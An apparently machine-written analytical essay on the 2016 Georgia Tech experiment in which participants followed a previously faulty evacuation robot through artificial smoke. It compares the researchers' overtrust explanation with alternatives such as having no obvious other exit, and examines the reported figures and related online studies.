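# Rival explanations for why people followed a broken evacuation robot

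## The Georgia Tech experiment and its results

The Georgia Tech evacuation experiment tested whether people would let a robot guide them out of a building on fire. Engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta staged the fire with artificial smoke and an alarm, and presented the results in March 2016 at a conference on human-robot interaction in Christchurch, New Zealand. Each of the 42 participants first followed a robot toward a meeting room. In most sessions, the robot either turned into the wrong room and drove in circles or stopped moving altogether. When the participants came out of the meeting room a little later, there was smoke in the hallway, and the robot was pointing away from the door they had used to enter the building. Thirty-seven of the 42 went where the robot pointed.

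The researchers called this overtrust, which implies that people followed the robot because they trusted it more than they should have. But people might have followed it for other reasons. Deciding between the explanations requires details of the procedure, such as what staff told participants beforehand and where the smoke was in relation to the two exits.

### Background

Guiding people out of a fire is a natural job for a robot because people tend to choose exits by habit. Alan Wagner, one of the engineers, notes in his lecture slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that evacuees usually leave by the door they came in through, and that casualties are high where crowds jam. His example is the Station nightclub fire of 2003, which killed 100 people. Georgia Tech's press release on the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), adds that people often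 stay put when a fire alarm sounds, and sometimes ignore a nearby exit in favor of a more familiar entrance. The engineers had in mind groups of robots stationed in high-rise buildings, which would point occupants toward exits and urge them to leave. Paul Robinette, who conducted the experiment as part of his doctoral work, explained in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that the group wanted robots to give people advice, whereas traditionally people tell robots what to do. Such a robot is useful only if people will leave their familiar route when it directs them to, but that willingness is dangerous when the robot is wrong.

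The evacuation experiment came late in a long series. The group first worked out what a guide robot should look like, in tests with 196 people who saw a virtual robot, 128 who saw one remotely and 48 who met one in person. (Those 48 are separate from the 42 in the evacuation experiment.) Wagner concluded that people can't tell where to go from a robot's motion alone, but that a robot with several arms can give directions they easily understand.

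Simulated evacuations on a computer screen followed. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reviews four years of this work, which involved more than 2,168 participants. In one simulation, people recruited online moved through a maze in first-person view and had 30 seconds to find an exit and "survive". They could choose to have a robot guide them. After the robot had guided them badly once, decisions to follow it in a second maze dropped by 50%. The physical experiment copied the scenario of a later simulation, set in a virtual office. In that scenario, a robot leads a person to a meeting room, either directly or by a needlessly long route. An emergency then breaks out, and the robot offers to show the way to an exit. Here too, far fewer people followed the robot if it had taken the long route.

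So when the researchers moved to a real building, they predicted that people who had watched the robot get lost would not follow it through smoke.

### A session from start to finish

The researchers recruited participants at Georgia Tech, most of them college students, and paid them $10 each. Nobody told them that the study was about emergencies or that one would occur. As far as they knew, they would follow a robot to a conference room, fill out a survey and read a magazine article.

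At the start of the guidance phase, the first part of the session, staff asked the participant to follow the robot. It was brightly colored and had the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, which gave participants a hint of its purpose well before any smoke appeared. A hidden researcher steered it throughout, a method roboticists call Wizard of Oz. Every wrong turn was therefore deliberate, and the researchers could use the same machine as a competent guide for one group of participants and an incompetent one for another.

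In the meeting room, the participant shut the door and started on the article and the survey about robots. Meanwhile, staff filled the hallway outside with artificial, non-toxic smoke until it set off the fire alarm. R&D World's account of the scene includes a buzzer and the words "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!"

This began the emergency phase. The participant opened the door and saw smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit with red LEDs and used its white arms as pointers. In the main study, the arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building. Following the robot now meant going where its arms pointed, rather than walking behind it as in the guidance phase. Participants could also go back to the door they had used on the way in, or stay where they were.

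The session closed with a questionnaire that covered, among other things, trust in the robot and how real the emergency had seemed.

### Where the smoke, the robot and the exits were

Participants had entered the building through a doorway with exit signs, the known exit, and walked through a hallway to the meeting room. The smoke was in that hallway. A person opening the meeting-room door could see the robot, and anyone heading back to the known exit would reach the robot first. The robot pointed away from the route participants had taken, toward a back exit at the rear of the building that they had not used. Wagner and colleagues add that the robot's direction conflicted with an emergency exit sign.

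The familiar exit was marked with signs, but the way to it led through the smoky hallway. The back exit was unfamiliar, and Georgia Tech mentions no smoke in that direction.

It is harder to establish whether participants walked through smoke before they reached the robot. Since the smoke and the robot were both visible from the open door, people probably stepped into the smoke or at least to its edge, and some told the researchers they had smelled it as well as seen it. But this doesn't show that they crossed a stretch of smoke to get to the robot. Neither Georgia Tech nor Wagner and colleagues give the distance from the door to the robot, or compare how thick the smoke was on either side of it.

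If the smoke was thickest between the robot and the known exit, turning toward the back exit was a reasonable way to avoid it, and a sensible person might have done the same without a robot. If participants had already come through the worst of the smoke before they met the robot, the air toward the known exit was clearer, and avoiding smoke explains much less of what they did. Georgia Tech's description of smoke in the hallway that participants had used to come in somewhat supports the first possibility, but it does not establish how much of that hallway still lay ahead of them.

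### Five conditions

The main study split 26 participants evenly between two conditions. In the efficient condition, the robot drove straight to the meeting room. In the circuitous condition, it led participants into a wrong room and went around in a circle twice before taking them to the right one. Both groups then faced the same emergency, in which the robot pointed to the back exit. The comparison is clean because the conditions differed only in what participants had seen the robot do a few minutes earlier.

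After everyone in both arms followed the robot, the researchers added three small conditions to find out what kind of failure would deter people from following it. Wagner lists five participants in the Immobilized condition and six in the Incorrect Guidance condition, which leaves five of the 42 for the Broken condition.

| Condition | People | Guidance phase | Emergency phase |
|---|---|---|---|
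| Efficient | 13 | Robot drove straight to the meeting room | Robot pointed to the back exit |
| Circuitous | 13 | Robot entered a wrong room and circled twice | Robot pointed to the back exit |
| Broken | 5 | Robot broke down | Robot pointed to the back exit |
| Immobilized | 5 | Robot broke down | Robot pointed to the back exit |
| Incorrect Guidance | 6 | Robot failed | Robot pointed to a dark room, partly obstructed |

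Georgia Tech does not name the separate conditions when it describes the breakdowns. The robot stopped moving, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In at least some sessions the experimenter apologized, said that the robot was broken "again", and gave directions for walking the rest of the way. These participants had clearer evidence that the robot was unreliable than those in the circuitous condition, who might have assumed that the robot had a reason for entering the wrong room, or not noticed that anything had gone wrong. They had also reached the meeting room without the robot's help, so they had never seen it complete the one task it had been given in front of them.

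In the Incorrect Guidance condition, the robot failed in both phases. Wagner and colleagues count 29 people for whom the robot made mistakes before the emergency, a total that must include the six participants in this condition, the 13 circuitous participants, and the ten in the Broken and Immobilized conditions. During the emergency, with smoke in the hallway, the robot directed the six to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. This was the only condition in which the robot's emergency directions were obviously bad. In the other four, it pointed to a real exit that would have led participants out of the building.

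### What people did

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues, 2016) reported that all 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, including all 13 whose robot had got lost and taken a circuitous route.

Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 participants across all five conditions followed the robot's instructions, two waited with the robot for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, so the five who did not were all among the 16 people in the three small follow-up groups.

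The three outcomes add up to 42, the number of volunteers Georgia Tech says were recruited. This suggests that the researchers excluded nobody, although a press release may well give only the final sample, while a paper would also list people whose sessions had to stop early.

The robot failed in different ways in the Broken, Immobilized and Incorrect Guidance conditions, so how the 11 divide among them is of some interest. Robinette and colleagues state that even when the robot pointed to the dark room, most people did not leave the way they had entered. Six people were in that condition, so "most" means at least four. That leaves at most two of the three people who used the known exit, so at least one person in the Broken or Immobilized condition must have walked away from a robot that was pointing to a real exit.

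One split that fits all of this is five of five people following the robot in the Broken condition, four of five in the Immobilized condition and two of six in the Incorrect Guidance condition, where two more waited and two left. This is the most natural split because compliance falls as the robot's failures get worse, but the totals fit equally well if four of five followed in both the Broken and Immobilized conditions and three of six in the Incorrect Guidance condition. In either case, compliance drops most where the robot's directions looked wrong during the emergency itself, and one or two of the ten people who were told the robot had broken down did not follow it.

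According to Georgia Tech, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency part of the experiment. This is true of most of the participants who did not follow the robot, but it cannot be true of all of them unless the researchers also counted something in the robot's behavior in the Broken or Immobilized conditions as an emergency-phase error.

Of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 24 (83%) followed it. This figure bears more directly on overtrust than the one most summaries lead with, which is that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot. Thirteen of those 37 were in the efficient condition, so they had seen the robot do its job well and had no reason from experience to doubt it.

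### Figures that disagree

Published summaries of the experiment contain a few loose statements, and two of them affect the headline result.

Georgia Tech's press release quotes Robinette as saying that "all of the volunteers followed the robot's instructions", right after describing a group of 42 that included people told by staff that the robot was broken. Robinette used the same figure when he told The Christian Science Monitor, for *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the team had not expected 100 percent of people to trust the robot. All 26 people in the main study followed the robot, but not all 42 volunteers did. Robinette gave R&D World the fuller tally at about the time the press release came out, so this looks like loose wording about which group he meant, not a dispute over what happened.

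The other discrepancy concerns one person. Wagner and colleagues count 27 of the 29 people whom the robot had failed as having followed it or stood by it, plus all 13 in the efficient condition. The total is 40 of 42, or 95%, a percentage that members of the group also quoted elsewhere in 2018. Robinette counts 37 people who followed and two who waited, for a total of 39 of 42, or 93%. Because 27 of 29 is also 93%, that percentage can refer to either group. Wagner and colleagues do not explain why they have one fewer person leaving by the known exit. Robinette's version is more useful because it sorts all 42 people by what they did and separates those who followed from those who waited. Waiting beside a robot differs from walking where it points, especially when it points to a dark room. Counting only those who followed, the figure is 37 of 42, or 88%.

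In a smaller inconsistency, Georgia Tech calls the magazine article in the meeting room unrelated, while Wagner and colleagues say it was about navigation. The difference could matter a little, because an article about navigation might have led some participants to guess that the walk out was also part of the study.

### Compliance, overtrust and the rival explanations

The researchers observed compliance, meaning that people did what the robot indicated, whatever their reason. Overtrust is a claim about the reason, namely that people relied on a robot more than its reliability warranted because they underestimated either the chance that it would fail or the harm if it did. A participant can comply without overtrusting, for instance by heading for the back exit because the air looks clearer there. Someone who waits in a smoky hallway for a broken robot to give better directions might be overtrusting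 it, even though they aren't strictly complying.

The distinction is easy to miss because the main study offers little evidence to separate the two. The robot's emergency directions led to a real exit, so nobody in those 26 sessions made an obviously bad choice. The claim that people overtrusted the robot depends entirely on what the 13 people in the circuitous condition had seen earlier, and on the assumption that a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room is more likely to be wrong about a fire exit.

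Each of five explanations would account for all 26 participants following the robot. The researchers' own is overtrust, meaning that people believed the robot was a better guide than its record justified and accepted a risk they should have refused. Another is that participants noticed no way out except the one the robot indicated, and so never weighed it against the known exit. They may also have doubted the robot but followed it because they did not believe in the fire and thought nothing would happen to them if the robot was wrong. A fourth explanation is demand characteristics, the cues in a study from which participants infer what behavior the researchers expect. Here, those cues would include having agreed at the start to follow a robot. Finally, participants may have thought the robot was carrying out the instructions of the researchers or of whoever ran the building, in which case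 its driving record would have had little bearing on whether they followed it.

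## The authors' explanation: too much trust in the robot

The researchers used a definition of trust from Alan Wagner's 2009 doctoral dissertation. Wagner defined trust as the belief, when one has put something at risk, that another party will act in a way that reduces that risk. A person who trusts a guide robot in a fire therefore stakes their safety on its directions and believes the directions will make them safer.

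Wagner illustrates the idea with a trust fall, in which one person leans back and relies on a partner to catch them. Staying upright is worth 6 points whatever the partner does. Leaning back is worth 12 points if the partner catches the person and 0 if not. Someone who puts the chance of a catch at *p* can expect 12*p* points from leaning back, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above one half. Overtrust here means overestimating the chance of a catch or underestimating how much the fall would hurt.

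In the smoky hallway, following the robot corresponds to leaning back, and returning to the known exit corresponds to staying upright. A participant who had watched the robot get lost should lower their estimate of *p*. But the comparison holds only if participants saw the known exit as a real option and thought a wrong turn could harm them. On Wagner's definition, someone who believed they were in no danger cannot be trusting the robot, however closely they follow it, because they had nothing at risk.

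If participants did trust the robot, their trust despite its poor record still needs explaining. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the researchers surmised that the robot may have become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency.

In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Schneier (2016) wondered how the robot would rank against authority figures such as a man in a hazmat suit. A reader called Roger replied in the comments that an emergency guide can be an authority in the sense of having useful information, which is unrelated to social authority. Participants trusted the robot in Wagner's sense if they thought it knew the building better than they did, but they could have followed it as they would obey an official without having any opinion of its navigation.

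The group's own comparison with firefighters also doesn't separate trust from authority. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) wrote in *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* that people in emergencies follow firefighters' directions because they trust them. Trust is surely part of the reason, but firefighters also have the authority to order people out of a building.

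### How following became the measure of trust

Robinette and colleagues measured a decision because nobody can observe a belief directly. In the 2015 report, they treated trust as yes-or-no, reasoning that many important situations offer little middle ground. A person either gets into an autonomous car or doesn't, and a person in a burning building either takes the robot's route or finds another.

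The group also asked people whether they had trusted the robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, reasoned that people who rely on a robot without reporting trust may have some other motive, such as the novelty of following one, and that people who report trust without relying on the robot may be giving the answer they think sounds best. This is a sensible safeguard, and it means that by the group's own standard, following the robot does not establish trust unless participants' statements support it.

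### What participants said

The researchers report that most participants in the building said afterward that they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because it would not or could not be programmed to mislead people. Wagner also notes that participants said they trusted the robot and had focused on it during the emergency, but he doesn't say how many did. Some gave the "Emergency Guide Robot" sign as their reason, according to Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016).

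The belief that the robot knew more is close to what the trust explanation predicts. The remark about programming instead expresses confidence in the robot's makers, which someone could have while thinking the robot navigated poorly.

Asking people about trust after they have followed a robot also suggests an explanation they might not have thought of themselves. Answering "yes" makes their behavior sound sensible, while "no" amounts to admitting that they followed a machine they did not trust during a fire. The group found a similar problem in pilot studies for the online mazes, where some people thought that disagreeing with a statement about trust meant they had actively distrusted the robot. The researchers therefore added a third answer, "Trust was not involved in my decision." This gave people a neutral option, but the question still mentioned trust and none of the other possible reasons.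 Asking people why they went that way, before anyone mentioned trust, would have been a better test.

Self-reports can still be informative when people in different conditions answer the same question. A leading question should push everyone in the same direction, so if one group reports far less trust than another, the wording cannot fully explain the difference. The researchers' online studies found large differences of this kind. Some participants were also willing to say that they had used a robot without trusting it. In one maze experiment, 20 of the 42 people who chose a robot again after it had failed them did not report trusting it, and 12 of those 20 gave curiosity as their reason.

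This makes the statements from the physical experiment somewhat more credible, since people evidently don't always claim trust to justify what they did. But everyone in the main study followed the robot, so there was no way to check whether people with more trust in the robot were more likely to follow it.

### What a failure did to following online

If trust depends on performance, people who watch a robot fail should be less willing to follow it. Seeing the failure made no visible difference in the main study, though it usually made a large difference in the group's earlier simulations.

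The 2017 paper covers two versions of the maze simulation. In both, people chose whether to use the robot in a first maze and again in a second. The robot led them straight to the exit, wandered before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. For each version, the researchers analyzed the second choices of 90 people who had used the robot the first time.

The first experiment had 106 participants, who could earn a $1 bonus in each maze by getting out within 30 seconds. After that, the bonus shrank to zero over the next minute. Most people who had seen the robot fail used it again, although fewer than half said they trusted it.

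The second experiment, with 129 participants, replaced the bonus with simulated survival. The instructions asked people to act as they would in a real emergency, and a countdown gave them 60 seconds to get out. (The group's later review gives a limit of 30 seconds, which is the limit in the office simulation.) A failure cut use of the robot roughly in half, and people's choices matched their reported trust much more closely than in the first experiment. The correlation between the two (0 means no association and 1 a perfect match) was 0.745 in the second maze, compared with 0.422 when only money was at stake. In both experiments, it made little difference whether the robot had wandered or had stopped short of the exit.

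The closest comparison is the virtual office, whose scenario the physical experiment copied. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner showed participants in the meeting room a message announcing a fire alarm and told them they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to a marked exit about as far away. Participants could also go back to the main entrance.

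| Experiment | What was at stake | Followed after good guidance | Followed after poor guidance | Reported trust: good / poor guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus maze | Money | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 80% / 40% |
| Emergency maze | Simulated survival | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) | 90% / 37% |
| Virtual office | Simulated survival | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 | 66% / 21% |
| Real building, main study | Apparent fire | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | No breakdown by condition |

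If the 13 people in the circuitous condition had behaved like those in the virtual office, about three of them would have followed the robot. Some may have followed it because they didn't regard the detour as a failure. In the virtual office, 21 of the 58 people who took the circuitous route said the robot had done a good job of guiding them. But almost two thirds said it had not, and if a similar proportion in the building had thought so, at least a few people should have refused to follow it.

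The 26 may also leave out people who never got as far as choosing. Engadget mentions two participants who never left the room and two more the researchers removed from the study. None of the four are in the usual total of 42. Counting the two who stayed in the room would lower the main study's result to 26 of 28 at worst, which is still far from the online result.

### Why the contrast does not identify a cause

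A real building may be more convincing than a computer screen, and Wagner suggests that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of trust. That is plausible, but the virtual and physical experiments also differed in many other ways.

| | Virtual office | Real building |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Image on a screen | Physical machine nearby |
| Signs of danger | Written message and a countdown | Smoke and a sounding alarm |
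| What people knew | The emergency was simulated | Staff had announced no emergency |
| Other ways out | Visible sign to an exit about equally far away | Marked exit along the smoky hallway |
| Instructions for leaving | Any path allowed, with no effect on pay | None given in advance |
| Participants | Online workers, average age about 32 | Mostly college students |
| Researchers | Absent | Present in the building |

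Nearly every row could support one of the rival explanations. People may have followed the physical robot because the other exit was harder to see or reach, or because nobody had told them they could take any path. They may also have felt awkward refusing with researchers present. Since all of these things changed together, comparing 24% with 100% shows that something about the physical experiment mattered, but not what. To find out, the researchers would have had to change one thing at a time, for instance by telling half the participants in the real building that they could leave by any route in any alarm.

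Robinette and colleagues acknowledged in the 2017 paper that the results of the physical experiment raised questions about why people behaved differently in the two settings, and that it was hard to tell which setting was closer to a real emergency.

The online results, however, are evidence against time pressure alone being enough to explain the behavior. People in the virtual office had half a minute to get out, with a countdown on the screen, and most of them stopped following the robot that had guided them badly. If time pressure makes people treat a robot as an authority, it must do so together with something the simulation lacked.

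The online experiments suggest that danger makes people trust the robot less. In the first maze, before anyone had seen the robot perform, 85% of people chose it when they stood to lose money, compared with 70% when they stood to lose their simulated lives. Many people in the emergency version said that they did not want to put their life in the hands of a machine. They also became more sensitive to the robot's failures. If the smoke made participants in the building feel that more was at stake, we would expect from these results that they would be more cautious toward a robot that had got lost. Instead, they seem to have behaved more like people in the bonus maze, who went on using a robot they had seen fail. This does not fit well with the idea that greater danger produced greater trust, though it does not prove that participants felt safe in the smoke, since fear in a real hallway may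 work differently from pressure in a game.

### Good at emergencies, or repaired in the meantime

Participants might have noticed the robot's failures and still had a reason to trust it in the fire. Commenters on Schneier's post suggested two such reasons. Neither is backed by data, but the group's other experiments allow a partial test of both.

A reader called Daniel argued that the robot's sign made the earlier failure irrelevant. He reasoned that an "Emergency Guide Robot" is meant to guide people in emergencies, so escorting them badly to a conference room is little evidence of how well it does its main job. Another reader, boog, objected that the two jobs are essentially the same, since both consist of guiding someone from one place to another. A third, paul, pointed out that people are used to navigation systems that get some routes wrong and others right.

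Boog seems to have the stronger engineering argument. A robot that cannot find a meeting room on an ordinary day has given people little reason to think it can find an exit in smoke. But participants' beliefs matter more here, and the comments that Engadget mentions show that the sign influenced some of them. A newcomer could plausibly imagine that the robot had a separate emergency system with its own map of the exits.

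In the virtual office, the robot also carried signs identifying it as an emergency guide and made its mistake on an ordinary trip to a meeting room. If the label were enough to excuse the mistake, most people there should have followed the robot when the alarm went off, but only 24% did.

Daniel proposed an experiment in which both situations were emergencies, so that people would see the robot fail at its main job. The emergency maze had essentially that design, although it was online. If he is right, a failure there should have damaged trust more than one on the way to a meeting room. But the drop was larger in the virtual office, from 71% to 24%, than in the maze, from 97% to 52%. The comparison is rough because the researchers analyzed only maze participants who had already chosen the robot once, and the office offered a clearly marked alternative. Still, it doesn't suggest that people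 generally excuse an emergency robot for getting lost on routine errands. A sign on a real robot in a smoky hallway may influence people more than one in a simulation, but testing that would require an experiment in which only some robots carry the sign.

The other reason is that participants assumed someone had fixed the robot, as a reader called Jon suggested about the sessions in which it broke down. An experimenter had stepped in and taken charge of both the participant and the robot, so when the robot reappeared, participants would naturally think the experimenter had dealt with the fault. The robot's lights and moving arms would have supported that impression. The fault had also been in the robot's movement, which would not necessarily stop it from pointing to the right door.

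This is a reasonable explanation of why most of the ten people in the Broken and Immobilized conditions followed the robot. It is weaker where the experimenter said the robot was broken "again", which suggests that earlier repairs had not lasted. It also does not easily explain the behavior of the 13 people in the circuitous condition, who saw no breakdown that would prompt a repair and were not told that anything was wrong.

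Some people expect a robot to improve even when they haven't been told of a repair. In the emergency maze, 31 people used a robot again after it had failed. Six of them said they thought it would do better the second time, while 13 mentioned curiosity. Expecting improvement could account for a few of the people in the circuitous condition, but probably not all of them.

The trust-repair experiment tested the effect of the robot addressing its own mistake, with 319 participants across eight conditions. In some conditions, a speech bubble above the robot displayed an apology or a promise to do better. Neither message produced a statistically significant increase in following when it appeared straight after the bad guidance, but both did when they appeared during the emergency, as did the claim that the robot's exit was closer. The experimenter in the real building apologized at the time of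 the breakdown, when an apology would have had little effect, judging by the online results. The comparison is imperfect because a human apologized on the robot's behalf, and nobody in the simulation had announced a breakdown.

On either assumption, participants still trusted the robot, but their trust looks less foolish. Someone who reads an official-looking sign, or sees a machine working again after a member of staff has attended to it, has evidence for relying on it. If that evidence is misleading, the person still trusts the robot more than its reliability warrants. But a mistake about a particular machine in unusual circumstances gives little support to the broader claim that people will follow robots blindly.

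### Following as a measure in later work

Later writers on human-robot interaction have cited the experiment as evidence that even openly showing people a robot's limits does not prevent overtrust. Wagner presents as a follow-up a study by Serena Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure dormitory door. Fifteen students said afterward that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. The students did not know they were in an experiment, which is an advantage over the Georgia Tech study. But they may have opened the door out of politeness or curiosity, or because they judged a bomb very unlikely, so letting the robot in is not enough to show misplaced trust.

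In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 unsuspecting people and had a robot offer to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They recorded people's impressions of the robot as well as their decision to follow it, so the study could at least detect a mismatch between the two. Some other researchers who stage emergencies define overtrust by whether participants follow the robot. Under that definition, an experiment can count how many people overtrust a robot but cannot show that they followed it for some other reason.

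## Following because no other way out was obvious

People can follow a robot without trusting it if they can't think of anywhere else to go. On this explanation, participants never compared the back exit with the door they had entered through, so the robot's earlier bad driving made no difference.

### What participants could see and remember

The back exit was new to participants, and many may not have known the rest of the building either. They had followed a guide to the meeting room, and people who are guided often remember less of the route than people who find their own way. Those in the circuitous condition had also gone into a wrong room and around in circles.

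Then the hallway filled with smoke. Roger, a commenter on Schneier's post, judged from the researchers' video that people could see only a couple of feet ahead, and that the robot's upper lamps shone in their faces while the walls stayed dark. He guessed that nine in ten people would have had no idea how to find the exit. He had no data for this, and participants could evidently see as far as the robot. But a robot covered in red LEDs is much easier to see in smoke than a doorway, and participants came to it before they could reach any exit they knew.

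The engineers wanted the robot to be hard to ignore. *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* (Robinette and Howard) had used a simulation with 15 volunteers, partly to find out what design would best attract attention in smoke. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) recommends that evacuation robots use movement, lights and sounds to capture people's attention. A robot that does this well will draw people's eyes away from exit signs, whether or not they believe its directions.

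In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2016), Robinette explained that the front door had an exit sign and the back door did not, and the interviewer called the front door a "pretty obvious alternative". But Wagner reports in his slides that few participants noticed the exit sign and that their scores on a confusion scale changed noticeably. He doesn't say how many noticed the sign or how the researchers found out. Participants who missed the sign may still have remembered the door they came in by.

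### What "no alternative" could mean

Some participants may not have seen or remembered the known exit. Wagner comes close to this explanation when he writes that people in emergencies tend to be confused, inattentive and "reactive to the robot without consideration of its performance". If participants did not consider the robot's performance, they can hardly have overestimated it. If they had missed or forgotten the exit, a reminder of where it was should have sent many of them back to it.

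Others may have remembered the door and thought it unsafe. David E., another of Schneier's readers, pointed out that people learn from childhood not to walk into smoke and to take the clearest exit. If this was their reason, they would have avoided the door even with no robot in the hallway. All five conditions included the robot, so nobody knows how many people would have avoided the door without it.

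A person might also have inferred that the known exit was unsafe from the fact that the robot pointed away from it. A commenter called Cranky Observer suggested that the robot might have detected flames behind the exit door. Another, Chelloveck, compared the robot to an electronic road sign, which drivers follow over a fixed one because someone can update it. This reasoning is a form of trust, since the participant sees two options and believes the robot over the exit sign. "I thought the other way was blocked" therefore counts against the trust explanation only if the person concluded this from looking at the smoke.

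Participants may also have known about the door and thought they could reach it, but still not felt free to use it, perhaps because they felt that a fire left them no time to consider alternatives. They may also have felt obliged to the researchers, or to whoever had deployed the robot, but those are separate explanations with their own evidence.

### How a doubtful participant could still choose to follow

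Someone can notice a robot's failure, lower their opinion of it by a sensible amount, and still follow it. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody measured anything like them in the experiment.

Suppose a participant starts out 90% sure that the robot is a sound guide. They think a sound guide would take a circuitous route to the meeting room 10% of the time, and an unsound one 60% of the time. Out of 100 such robots, 90 are sound, and 9 of those wander. The other 10 are unsound, and 6 of those wander. A participant who has watched the robot wander is therefore dealing with one of 15 robots, of which 9 are sound:

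P(sound | circuitous) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6

The participant's confidence that the robot is sound has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 when the hallway fills with smoke. Suppose that a sound robot always points to a clear exit and, pessimistically, that an unsound one never does. Following the robot then has a 0.6 chance of success. If the participant thinks the remembered route has a 0.5 chance of being clear, following is still the better choice.

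By the same reasoning, a participant in the efficient condition would become more confident in the robot. If 90% of sound robots and 40% of unsound ones drive straight to the room, the participant's belief that the robot is sound rises from 0.9 to about 0.95. The two groups now have very different opinions of the robot, but a yes-or-no choice would not reveal this, because 0.95 and 0.6 are both above 0.5 and so everyone follows it.

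Fairly small changes to the inputs reverse the choice.

| Change to the example | Belief in the robot | Chance the remembered route is clear | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | Follow the robot |
| Participant can see the known exit through thin smoke | 0.60 | 0.80 | Use the known exit |
| Participant starts only 80% sure of the robot | 0.40 | 0.50 | Use the known exit |
| A sound robot would wander only 5% of the time | 0.43 | 0.50 | Use the known exit |
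| Robot fails again, and the second failure is as telling as the first | 0.20 | 0.50 | Use the known exit |

With the other numbers unchanged, the participant should abandon the robot if their starting belief is below about 0.86, or if they think the remembered route has more than a 0.6 chance of being clear. The known exit is also the better choice if getting stuck in an unfamiliar part of the building would be more than 1.25 times as bad as finding the remembered route blocked.

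The last row of the table resembles the Incorrect Guidance condition, where compliance seems to have dropped most.

The example also shows a problem with using the circuitous walk to test trust. Circling gave participants a reason to doubt the robot, but it may also have made them depend on it more, by leaving them less sure of the way back. Suppose someone who kept their bearings gives the remembered route a 0.7 chance of being clear, and someone who lost them gives it 0.5. If both give the robot a 0.6 chance of being right, the first person leaves by the known exit and the second follows the robot.

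The ten people in the Broken and Immobilized conditions provide a partial test of this explanation, because at least some of them finished the walk on an experimenter's directions and had less reason to be disoriented. Eight or nine of the ten still followed the robot.

The same beliefs could account for the much lower compliance in the virtual office, where people could see a sign to another exit and a belief of 0.6 in the robot would not have been enough. But with suitable numbers this explanation fits almost any result, so it needs measurements to support it. It also doesn't easily explain why all 13 participants followed the robot. People differ in how confident they are, so if the typical participant preferred the robot by only 0.6 to 0.5, a few should have gone the other way.

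The example also doesn't rule out overtrust, because the participant may have had no good reason to start at 0.9. Chelloveck's reason was that he would assume somebody had tested an "Emergency Guide Robot" when he first met one. If an untried robot deserves a starting belief of only 0.5, that belief should fall to about 0.14 after the circuitous walk, and anyone still at 0.6 trusts the robot far too much.

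### Asking people why they would follow

Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) argued in *More Than Trust* that people may follow a robot in a fire because they feel they have no choice. They thought the Georgia Tech group's question about trust might have hidden other reasons, so they asked an open question: "Why did you comply?"

They ran three pilot studies, all using the same three situations. In the fire scenario, an alarm sounds and a robot approaches and says, "This is not a drill. Please follow me to the assembly point." In another, a robot asks for the person's driver's license or other ID, and in the third, a robot asks them to unplug the internet cable of a malfunctioning cleaning robot. Participants had never met the robot and had no chance to learn how well it worked.

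The first pilot tested whether the robot's appearance and manner mattered. The researchers showed 46 people from a university videos of two robots and interviewed them in person. TIAGo had a partly human shape, and the Turtlebot was a small box on wheels. In the fire scenario, 93% said they would follow TIAGo and 79% the Turtlebot. People who refused doubted that the robot could get them to the assembly point.

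This difference does not fit well with the idea that people follow only because they have no other option. Someone with nowhere else to go should follow a box on wheels as readily as a robot with shoulders. At least some participants seem to have judged how competent the robot was.

In the second pilot, 50 people recruited online rated six versions of the robot's request for persuasiveness. Five added an assurance, such as a statistic, a colleague's example or background information, and the sixth only repeated the instruction. In the fire scenario, plain repetition received the most top ratings (12), followed by the robot pointing to the evacuation notice (11). Participants said they wanted short, sharp instructions in an emergency and had little use for statistics. The average ratings ranked the versions differently, so this is weak evidence about which works best, but it suggests that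 many people in a fire would not stop to consider whether to trust a robot.

In the third pilot, another 50 people answered online questions about whether they would comply and why, and then about whether it would matter if a specialist had deployed the robot. In the fire scenario, the specialist was a fire marshal.

| Request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had deployed the robot |
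|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot in a fire | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over ID | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 32% | 44% |

Naming a specialist raised compliance by 12 percentage points for the ID and the cable, but by only 2 points, or one person, for the fire. Nearly everyone was already willing to follow the robot in the fire, so there was little room for an increase.

The reasons people gave for following the robot are more informative. One had no idea where else to go and wrote that "my only option is to follow". Another mentioned being alone in an unfamiliar place and panicking to get out. A third would rather gamble that the robot belonged to the organization than risk being in a fire. Weerawardhana and colleagues group this answer with the one about having only one option, but it is closer to the worked example, because the person sees a risk in following the robot and decides that the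 fire is worse.

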